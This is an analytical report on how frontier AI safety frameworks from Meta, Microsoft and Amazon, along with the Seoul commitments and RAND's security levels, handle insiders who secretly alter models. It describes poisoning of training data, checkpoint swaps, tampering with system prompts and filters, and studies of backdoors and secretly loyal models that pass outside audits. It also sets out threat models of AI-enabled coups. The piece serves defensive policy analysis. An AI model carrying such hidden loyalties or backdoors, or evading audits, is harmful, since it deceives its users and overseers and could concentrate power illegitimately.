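# Insider tampering with AI models in the safety frameworks of Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

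## Stealing a model and secretly changing it

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in 2023. Many other companies have published their own since 2024 under various titles, including Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Most of a typical framework covers what a model might help people do, such as make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A shorter part usually covers security, or how the company will protect the model itself.

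Discussions of that second subject tend to center on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and security specialists call copying them out of the company without permission weight exfiltration. An insider, meaning an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to the company's systems, could do this, or could secretly change how the model behaves without taking the weights. Insider tampering here means an insider's unauthorized change to a model's training, weights, instructions or safeguards. It is an open question whether the frameworks treat tampering as a separate threat from theft, or mention it at all.

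Information security has long distinguished confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping data and systems free of unauthorized changes. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, classifies stealing a model's weights as a breach of confidentiality and planting a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only under chosen conditions) as a breach of integrity.

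### Where an insider can change a model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training they turn the model into a usable assistant, largely by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behavior. Whoever supplies data for either stage has some influence over the model. Outsiders can add to the pretraining text. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025; DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs to be an insider. Insiders also have the advantage of being able to study the filters that screen the data. Banerjee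 and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web. An attacker could also weaken a filter so that it lets bad data through.

Someone can also change a model by tampering with its training code or reward signals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the training code shifts the weights toward answers that scored well. If someone changes the grading, the model learns different habits from the same questions, and a person reading the questions would find nothing wrong with them. *Development-time threats*, part of the guidance from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, classes reward functions with human-feedback data, agent configuration and system prompts as things that shape behavior and need restricted access and a record of versions.

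During a training run, engineers save snapshots of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure or go back to an earlier state. An insider who can write to the storage where these files are kept could replace one with a version trained elsewhere, and the run would continue from the replacement. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and take it seriously. They worry less about crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because developers record the model's error at each checkpoint and a sudden jump would stand out.

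An insider could make the same swap with the finished weights, but it would be easier to detect because a finished file should not change. The company can compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and periodically check that the model it is serving still matches. This check is harder to use during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no stable fingerprint to compare them with.

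An insider could also tamper with two things outside the weights, the system prompt and the filters. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user's message. Changing it requires no training and takes effect immediately, as changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025. A deployed model usually also has filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. An insider could loosen a filter for one topic or one customer's account. After either change, the weights would still match their fingerprint.

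### Copying out and altering in place

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known study of the subject, assumes that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, a size that makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. A thief also needs computing power to run the stolen copy. The theft leaves the company's own model in working order.

An insider who tampers with a model takes nothing from the company, which runs the altered model on its own machines and under its own name for customers who trust it. The company can't discover the tampering by finding a copy elsewhere. Tampering can also harm people who use the model as intended, while the danger of theft comes from what the thief does with the model.

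RAND's study, a common reference point for weight security, covers stealing a model but not secretly changing it. Its scope chapter limits the work "exclusively" to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The researchers acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity also matters, but left it for others. Their reason was partly practical, since the weights concentrate all the money and skill that went into a model, and a company can guard them more easily than training data, which often comes from public sources. RAND (2026) extended the framework to cover the theft of algorithmic secrets as well. Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives defenders concrete advice.

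### An employee adds some examples

Suppose an employee who prepares fine-tuning data is authorized to open and edit the files. The employee adds examples that teach the model to favor one party, such as a supplier or a politician, when users ask for advice on matters where that party has a stake. The next scheduled fine-tuning run uses the altered data. The model passes its usual tests, and the company releases it to customers.

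The standard defenses against theft could all work perfectly and the model would still favor the supplier. Encryption protects a file from people who lack the key, but the employee has the key or works on a system that decrypts the file automatically. The altered weights then go into encrypted storage just as the proper ones would have. Limits on outgoing data have no effect because no data goes out. The employee may not even be on the short list of people with access to the weights, and doesn't need to be, because the training job writes the change into them.

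Other controls are more likely to work, though each has a gap. The most direct is change control, a set of rules requiring someone to request, review, approve and record a change before it takes effect. A reviewer who reads the new examples may recognize the employee's slant, but would sometimes miss it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 examples meant to give it a hidden habit of answering one named user in German. The examples were lists of numbers and contained no German. They had no effect on their own, but once the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered that user in German 72% of the time. A reviewer who looked only at the new batch, or who tested a model trained on that batch alone, would have approved it. The researchers used small models and purpose-built data, but the result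 suggests that reviewers need to test the whole training mixture.

Signed records of data and code also help. If the company signs the approved version of a dataset and the training system accepts nothing else, the employee can't add examples after approval, and investigators can later find out who added what. This would give some training integrity, the assurance that a company trained a model only with data, code and goals it had properly approved. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that fingerprints and signs datasets and models during training. It accepts only training programs approved in advance, for fairly simple tasks, because anyone able to run their own code during training could falsify the record. Engineers at a frontier developer would find that restriction hard to work under because they constantly write new training code. A signature also certifies only that a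 file is the approved one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes checking signed claims about a model before it moves to the next stage, starts from the premise that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

Under the two-person rule, no one can complete a sensitive action without a second person's approval. OWASP recommends a similar safeguard, known as separation of duties, for system prompts and other material that shapes a model's behavior, with different people writing, reviewing and deploying it. The two-person rule stops a lone employee unless the second person approves without looking. It is less effective against senior leaders, who, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that are supposed to catch them.

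### Why it matters: secret loyalties

The case for treating tampering as a severe risk rests on the possibility that it could help a small group seize power. That would be worse than a fraud a company could survive, such as a model that nudges customers toward one supplier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes how this could happen. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check if the systems answered to a small group. One way to gain such control is to train a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person's or group's interests. A few people at a developer, possibly including its chief executive, could do this. Governments and armed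 forces might then adopt the model because it behaves well in every test. If the company uses its models to build their successors, a loyal model could also pass the loyalty on to them.

A company's leaders are responsible for defending its models against theft, but under this argument they are also among the people who might give a model secret loyalties.

Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for someone across many situations, but expected that they might gain both in the near future. They considered simple backdoors already feasible, and the best-known measurement, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), supports this. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Around 250 poisoned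 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the total.

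The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or a couple of megabytes. An alarm set to detect terabytes of data going out would not detect a file of that size coming in.

That figure is for a simple behavior, though, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more demanding behavior seems to take more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more complex backdoor could survive all later clean training, but with 2,500 documents it appeared on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

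The experiment closest to the employee's case is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). They fine-tuned three small open models to encourage harmful acts in favor of one politician when a user showed certain views, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 1% when they swapped in a different politician. They then tried to detect it from outside, by questioning the models and by several more elaborate methods. Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about found nothing, even when they knew the conditions that triggered the behavior. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts.

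Checking the training data worked better than testing the finished model. A second AI model rated how worrying samples of the training conversations looked, and it picked out poisoned ones even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. The loyalty also took far more training to instill than a simple backdoor. So an insider who wants something subtle may have to leave more evidence in the data, and the company's best chance of finding it is to check the data before training.

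### Do access controls cover both?

A security engineer could reasonably object that this section overstates the difference between stealing a model and changing it. Most protection starts with deciding who can access which systems, and someone without access can neither copy a model nor change it. OWASP lists a single control for protecting training data, source code, configuration and parameters during development, and justifies it on both grounds, since a leak harms confidentiality and an unnoticed change can poison the model. Staff vetting and logs of who did what also work against both theft and tampering. Companies also review code for ordinary engineering reasons, whether or not a safety framework mentions it. There is also a case for putting theft first. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as only moderately likely to attack a model's integrity, less likely than nation-states, and they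 think criminals after money would rather steal weights or run ordinary scams.

Much of this is right, and a company may have defenses against tampering even if its framework doesn't mention them. But the reply is most convincing for people who have no legitimate reason to use the system, and the employee in the example had one. Permission to read a file is also different from permission to write to it. A company can let only a handful of people read the weights while hundreds can edit the data and code that produce them.

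Preventing theft can conflict with preventing secret changes. Dividing knowledge among small teams makes secrets harder to steal, but Banerjee and Aarne note that it also concentrates power in the few researchers who understand how the training data is filtered. Fewer people can then notice if one of those researchers changes something.

### Five questions for a framework

The wording of a framework therefore matters. "Exfiltration" means theft and nothing else. "Modification" means tampering. "Unauthorized access" could mean either, and a company that promises to prevent it may stop some tamperers without having thought about them. What a text commits a company to and what its general controls might achieve anyway are separate matters. Five questions help to keep them apart, and they apply to every developer alike:

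1. What does the framework protect? It may name only the weights, or also the training data, code, reward signals, system prompts and filters.
2. From whom? Some threats come from outside hackers and foreign states, others from employees and contractors. Executives are a harder case, since they may control the safeguards.
3. Against which act? The text may speak of theft, of unauthorized changes, or of something vague enough to cover both.
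4. By which controls? Encryption and limits on outgoing data address theft. Change control, signed records and a two-person rule can address tampering, provided they cover the places where someone could make the change.
5. When do the controls apply? Many safeguards could start only once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. That may be early enough to stop a thief, who wants the finished model. It is too late to stop someone who altered the training data months before.

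## 2024: the Seoul commitments link insider threats to model weights

On May 21, 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These voluntary promises, usually called the Seoul commitments, are a main reason so many developers now have a safety framework, because every signatory without one agreed to publish one. The companies also promised that they would "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

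That phrase applies insider safeguards only to model weights and does not mention training data, training code, reward signals, system prompts or filters. The commitments mention weights once more, in a paragraph on how companies will keep risks within limits, which gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example.

The verb "protect" is broader than "prevent theft", so the phrase could be read as covering an insider who overwrites a file of finished weights. The phrase is much harder to read as covering an employee who adds slanted examples to fine-tuning data and never opens the weights file.

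### The White House wording

The phrase dates from July 2023, ten months earlier, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy-rights group, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has the same 14 words. The Seoul text repeats all eight White House commitments in their original order, lightly edited, as a list of "current best practices". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names the American commitments among those that the Seoul ones build on.

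The Seoul version drops the explanation that came with the phrase in 2023. At the White House, the companies had agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". They would limit access to people whose jobs required it and run an insider-threat detection program as strong as the one for their most valuable trade secrets. They would also keep the weights in a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". These measures are all meant to stop weights from getting out. The introduction to the White House document more broadly gives companies a duty of "safeguarding their models against cyber and insider threats", which could include secret changes to a model, but the commitment itself narrows this to the weights.

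A wider version already existed by the time of the Seoul summit, in the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The code calls for insider-threat safeguards "across the AI lifecycle" and suggests securing algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights. It also calls for developers to make datasets and development decisions traceable, which would help an investigator work out who changed what. But its passage on detecting insiders focuses on trade secrets and access to unreleased weights, in language very close to the White House's. The British press release says the Seoul commitments build on this code too, so the drafters chose the narrower of the two versions available to them.

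### Who signed, and what they had to publish

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris (MLex, 2025).

Each company had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. It had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, describe those safeguards, and say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during training where appropriate. These terms allowed companies to discuss insiders who alter training data but did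 not require them to.

The companies could leave details out of public documents if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They were still supposed to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. Security details could easily fall under this exception. If a framework doesn't mention tampering, that is therefore good evidence that the company has made no public promise about it, but weaker evidence that the company does nothing about it.

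*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the AI evaluation nonprofit METR compiled around the time of the summit, shows 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI had published only a draft. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing that METR counted as a framework. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices.

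The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, was harsher. Using February 10, 2025, as the deadline, it concluded that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. No company got a grade above B-, and six got an F, according to its press release, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). There was little pressure on the rest to catch up. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that the organizers of the Paris summit left any follow-up on the promised frameworks out of the program. METR still counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

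### RAND's five security levels

The Seoul commitments specified what companies should protect but not how well. A RAND study published the same month provided a scale for measuring weight security. It examined what it would take to protect a frontier model's weights from attackers of different strengths. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribed employees and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. With the experts' help, the researchers scored how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

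The five security levels correspond to those five classes. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies |
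| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most operations by state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully separate network, supervised access for everyone |

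The RAND scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up. RAND's researchers wrote that the SL2 threat model excludes insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that promises SL2 for a dangerous model therefore hasn't promised to stop an employee from stealing it, let alone changing it. No company can promise SL5, because the researchers considered it not yet achievable and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

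The defenses at SL3 mostly reduce the number of people who can access the weights and make it hard to take copies. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that it must be limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. At SL4 the researchers added vetting of investors and others in positions of influence, which comes closer to addressing untrustworthy leaders, though the purpose is still to prevent theft of the weights.

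The study's list of attack vectors focuses on theft. The researchers left out poisoned training data because it is less likely to be a step toward stealing weights. They included compromised machine-learning software and backdoors in access-control systems, but as ways for a thief to get in.

A company that met SL3 in full would still stop some tampering. The benchmark covers the systems used for training and fine-tuning as well as those that serve customers. Requiring several people to approve sensitive operations on the weights could stop one employee from replacing a checkpoint, if the company counts writing to the file as a sensitive operation. SL3 also includes frequent integrity checks, in which staff compare machines with a trusted configuration. These checks might reveal altered software on a training server, but they would not reveal an altered dataset, because a correctly configured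 machine can still train on bad data.

### The 2026 extension also concerns secrecy

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the same method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. The researchers held a workshop with 20 experts, listed 44 attack vectors and defined five "insight security levels" to go with the original five. To protect its insights, a company first has to reach a suitable level for its weights and then add further measures.

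Ideas are harder to keep secret than weights, since an employee can give away an important technique in a conversation at a party. The researchers' main remedy is compartmentalization, splitting up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole.

This extension also focuses on secrecy, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined the threat as "loss of confidentiality" and considered integrity only where it affects confidentiality. They excluded raw datasets from what counts as an algorithmic insight. Together, the two studies therefore give companies detailed levels for protecting weights and techniques, but none for protecting training data. Companies that follow the second study closely may even make tampering harder to notice, for the reason Banerjee and Aarne gave about dividing knowledge among small teams.

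### The industry's own advice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, came closer to addressing insider tampering in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, which draws on what member companies have published and on talks with their security staff. The brief is short and general, but two of its basic principles, separation of duties and "quorum-based access" (a form of the two-person rule for security-critical tasks), are among the best defenses against a tampering employee. The Forum also recommends insider-threat programs that log what staff do, look for unusual behavior and limit the harm from "negligent or malicious behavior by insiders".

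That last phrase doesn't mention theft and is broad enough to include secret changes. However, the brief mentions tampering by name only once, in a recommendation that companies be able to restore a model quickly from backups after "corruption, tampering, or loss". Backups help much less against a hidden change than against obvious damage, because the company has no reason to restore anything. If the change came in through the training data, every copy saved afterward may also contain it. The Forum also doesn't list which actions should require a second approval, so a company could follow the brief by requiring two people to export the weights but only one to edit the fine-tuning data.

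### Did later frameworks inherit the focus on theft?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks and finds measures to keep model weights from unauthorized people in eleven of them, all but Naver's. METR was looking for these measures, so the count doesn't show how many frameworks deal with anything else, but most of the security passages it quotes are about theft or access. Developers may have taken this focus from the texts they worked with.

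Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accepted wording that linked insider threats to model weights in 2023 and again in 2024, before they published their frameworks. The Seoul commitments also called on signatories to explain their security measures, and gave controls on weights as the example. RAND offered its security levels as "a rough blueprint" for companies developing such policies, and Google DeepMind and Magic both cite RAND in their frameworks.

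Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in September and December 2023, before the Seoul summit and RAND's final study. RAND's researchers cited both frameworks and interviewed company staff, so some of the influence must have run from the companies to RAND. A common cause seems at least as likely. Weights are expensive to produce and a company loses a great deal if a rival gets them, so its security team has a commercial reason to worry about theft whether or not anyone publishes a study.

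Developers also had broader precedents to follow. The Hiroshima code mentioned datasets and algorithms, and the Forum's brief recommended controls that would work against tampering. So inherited wording probably explains why developers discuss insiders mainly in connection with weights, but not why they didn't also discuss tampering. Presumably they gave it little thought, considered it a lesser risk or preferred not to discuss it in public.

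Newer rules offer a way to test how much the wording affects companies' frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, lists "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". If companies mostly repeat the wording of the rules they are trying to meet, the frameworks they revise for California should start to mention modification by insiders, but only of the weights.

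## February 2025: the first frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Each company presented its framework as a response to the Seoul commitments. Under all three, the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it finds them. Meta's passage on security is a few lines in a table, and Microsoft's is about a page. Amazon's is longer because it includes an appendix on company-wide security practices.

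None of the three companies described an insider secretly changing a model. Microsoft promised to protect against insiders, but in a passage mostly about theft. Amazon came closest to addressing tampering, partly because it listed safeguards among the things to protect and partly because of ordinary engineering rules it already had.

### Meta's table of risk levels

Meta (2025) organizes version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, dated February 3, around catastrophic outcomes in two areas: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, the framework describes at least one threat scenario, such as a small group with little skill managing the complex laboratory work behind a weapon. Meta rates a model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario. The risk is critical if the scenario would not happen without the model and Meta can't reduce the risk, high if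 the model would help significantly, and moderate if it would not. For each rating, the framework includes a decision about the model and an entry on security.

| Rating | Decision | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Access "strictly limited to a small number of experts", with protections "to prevent hacking or exfiltration insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
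| High | Do not release | Access "limited to a core research team", with protections "to prevent hacking or exfiltration" |
| Moderate | Release | "Security measures will depend on the release strategy" |

Outside this table, Meta wrote almost nothing about its own security. It said that when it tests models it doesn't plan to release, it will take into account the measures "in place to prevent unauthorized access".

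Meta did not mention tampering, unauthorized changes or the integrity of its models. "Exfiltration" covers only theft. "Hacking" is broader, since an outsider who breaks in could alter a model as well as copy it, and defenses that keep outsiders out prevent both. But an employee who logs in as usual and edits a dataset they are allowed to edit hasn't hacked anything in the ordinary sense. Meta did not mention insiders at all, although the experts interviewed for RAND's study the year before had generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it.

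The limits on access would still help somewhat, because fewer people could replace a high-risk model's checkpoints if only a core research team could open it. Meta didn't specify what "access" covers, though, so the limits might not apply to people who only prepare data for fine-tuning.

Meta's promise to protect its models from hacking and exfiltration is, oddly, weaker for the more dangerous ones. The promise is unqualified for high-risk models, but covers critical ones only as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable". Perhaps Meta expected a critical model to attract attackers so capable that no company could guarantee to stop them. The commercial condition is harder to explain, because Meta would by then have stopped developing the model.

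Stopping development might incidentally make tampering easier to detect. Meta's definition of development includes training and fine-tuning, so during a stop only people working on safeguards should be changing the weights. Meta could record a fingerprint of the weights file and investigate any change that those people couldn't account for. Its framework doesn't mention such a check.

### Open release makes tampering more serious

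The entry for moderate models makes sense as a rule about theft. At the time, Meta intended to keep releasing models openly, publishing the weights for anyone to download. RAND excluded such models from its study because guarding particular copies has no value once a model is public.

If an insider plants a backdoor before an open release, everyone who downloads the model gets the backdoor, and Meta can't recall those copies. A hidden change would spread furthest in the models for which Meta made the vaguest security promise. Meta argued that openness lets outsiders assess its models independently, and people who have the weights can run tests that customers of a closed service can't. But they would still have to suspect tampering. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who questioned models from outside found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about.

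Meta could add outcomes to the framework if they met four criteria. An outcome had to be plausible, with a scenario that Meta could simulate. It also had to be catastrophic, impossible to achieve with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A coup of the kind Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, in which a few people seize power with secretly loyal AI systems, could arguably meet all four. However, simulating it would be awkward because the people who might attempt it include Meta's own staff. Version 1.1 includes no such outcome, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has since replaced it.

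### Microsoft's promise about insiders

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) rates a model's risk on a four-level scale from low to critical for each of three capabilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with major cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. The ratings determine how strictly the company protects the model. For a high-risk model, Microsoft promises security measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Neither Meta nor Amazon said so directly that it aimed to protect its dangerous models against insiders.

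Microsoft probably used "insider threats" to mean theft by insiders, although the phrase alone would also include an employee who alters training data. The phrase closely resembles RAND's definition of its third security level, which METR quotes as "thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and RAND's levels concern only theft. Microsoft also lists RAND's study among the outside standards and guides that it will apply "as relevant and appropriate".

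Microsoft's three examples of its requirements for a high-risk model support this reading. The company restricts access to the weights of its most capable models. It encrypts the weights and uses several layers of security, so that one still works if another fails. It also uses red teams, people hired or assigned to attack a company's defenses to find weaknesses. Their task is "to reasonably simulate relevant threat actors seeking to steal the model weights".

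The description of the red teams is the clearest evidence. A team with that task succeeds if it gets a copy of the weights out, and Microsoft would learn little from its report about whether one employee could secretly add examples to a dataset or swap a checkpoint. A company could test for tampering in a similar way, by asking a trusted employee to train a harmless behavior into a test model, such as ending certain answers with an odd word, and seeing whether anyone notices. Microsoft may do something like this, but it doesn't commit to it in its framework.

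The broadest wording is in the second example, where Microsoft promises defenses "across the lifecycle" of a model. That could include data collection and training. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes safeguards for infrastructure, models and systems, and "comprehensive protections for key assets", which would cover training data if that is a key asset. But Microsoft doesn't list its key assets, and the only lifecycle defense it names is encryption of the weights, so the text doesn't commit Microsoft to any controls on training data.

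### Who keeps access to the weights

Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models "other than for core research and for safety and security teams". These exceptions are reasonable because these teams need the weights to do their jobs, but they are also best able to change a model without anyone noticing. Core researchers write training code, choose data and decide what the model should learn. Safety teams fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, so changing a model's behavior is part of their normal work. Security teams typically manage the permissions and logs that investigators would use to trace a change.

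The restriction still helps, because fewer people can open and alter the weights, and a company can watch a small group more closely than a large one. But to guard against the people who still have access, Microsoft would need rules about what each of them can do alone. Its framework has no two-person rule and does not require one person to prepare a change and another to approve it. Meta's limit on access to a "core research team" has the same weakness.

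### What a tamper-resistant workstation protects

Microsoft was more tentative about critical-risk models, because it thought the necessary security practices needed more work. It wrote that the requirements would "likely include" limits on the physical bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world, which would slow a theft, and "hardened tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging".

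Hardening a workstation, the computer a developer uses, means removing unnecessary software and closing off ways to attack it. If the workstation is also tamper-resistant, an attacker can't easily open it, install a program on it or change its settings without leaving a trace. The company can then be more confident that a command from the machine came from the developer who logged in, and that no hidden program is copying files.

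A command from a workstation that nobody has tampered with may still be harmful. A developer with permission to start fine-tuning runs could start one with altered data. The training system would accept the job because it comes from an authorized person, and the model would change. To make the model resistant to tampering, a company would need controls on the training system, such as a rule that it accepts only data and code that a second person has approved and signed.

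Logging is the more useful part of the phrase. A detailed record of who ran which job could deter an insider, and it would help investigators once they knew something was wrong. But they couldn't detect the tampering from the record itself, because a run on altered data produces the same kind of log entry as any other run.

The workstation phrase had already appeared, almost word for word, in the first *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind (2024) published in May 2024. That document sets out five levels of security measures, numbered zero to four, to prevent the exfiltration of weights. Its fourth level calls for hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging for developers who can open the raw weights on their own, as "protection against exfiltration and account compromise". Microsoft also uses two other terms from the document, "access control list hygiene" and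 "high-trust developer environments". It may have taken all three from Google DeepMind or from a common source, but either way the phrase had been part of a defense against theft.

Microsoft did not adopt two other measures from Google DeepMind's list that would have been more useful against tampering. One is a "non-forgeable lineage of models", a record of which model came from which that nobody can fake. This would help to expose an insider who replaced a checkpoint with one trained elsewhere, because the replacement would have no valid history. It would help less against altered data, because a model trained on bad data would still have a valid history unless the record also covered the data. The other measure prevents people outside the core research team from accessing the raw weights on their own, unless they have a business need. Google DeepMind presented both as ways to prevent exfiltration,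 so any protection against tampering was a side effect.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a revision from February 2026, keeps the wording of the security section almost unchanged.

### Amazon adds guardrails

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Thresholds for three abilities: helping a non-expert produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; helping a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable software flaws; and fully automating AI research that leads to dangerous models. If a model reaches one of these thresholds, Amazon adds safety measures to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and security measures to prevent "unauthorized access to model weights or guardrails".

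By naming guardrails, which include the filters on requests and answers, Amazon extended its protection beyond the weights. An insider could alter these filters without touching the weights, and encrypting the weights does not protect them.

Amazon also wrote that unauthorized access "could enable a malicious actor to remove or bypass existing guardrails". This would cover both an employee who switched off a filter for one customer's account without permission to change it and a thief who copied the weights and ran them without filters. Amazon did not distinguish between these cases, but its wording covers at least one form of tampering, which neither Meta's nor Microsoft's clearly does.

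Amazon was concerned about the return of a dangerous capability. Its sentence ends with the malicious actor exceeding the thresholds, which means the model would again help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. By contrast, a person who plants a secret loyalty adds a behavior and can leave every guardrail in place, so the model would still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The employee who trains a model to favor one supplier doesn't remove a guardrail either.

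An insider who alters training data to weaken a model's refusals is a borderline case. Amazon lists training a model to behave safely among its safety measures, so the change could count as removing a guardrail. But it may not count as "unauthorized", because the people who prepare the data have permission to edit it. Amazon also refers more loosely to "inappropriate access risks", which might cover people who misuse legitimate permissions.

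### A review of training data

Of the three companies' frameworks, only Amazon's includes a check on training data. Its current safety measures include a review at various stages of training to find and "redact data that could give rise to unsafe behaviors". This review could catch a tampering employee even if Amazon designed it for other purposes, such as removing weapons instructions. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that checking data works better than testing the finished model for finding a hidden loyalty.

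Reviewers who look for unsafe content in Amazon's training data may see nothing wrong with examples that recommend one supplier. The review also doesn't protect the data from an employee who can edit it afterward. Amazon doesn't mention signing the approved version or checking that the training system uses that version.

Amazon also writes that it trains models to withstand malicious fine-tuning, but it means fine-tuning by customers, not insiders. Another passage says that its threat intelligence, abuse and insider-threat teams are building new ways to track advanced attackers, including how they try to get around the security of AI models. The aim is to prevent "side door" or "back door" access to frontier models. Here "back door" means a hidden way into a system, not a backdoor trained into a model. The passage shows that Amazon expected its insider-threat staff to help protect models.

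### Amazon's Appendix A

The framework's Appendix A summarizes, in nearly three pages, the "existing baseline security controls for Amazon employees and services". Amazon describes them as protection against both external and internal threats. Most are general company-wide rules, and they show what ordinary security might achieve against tampering without a specific policy against it.

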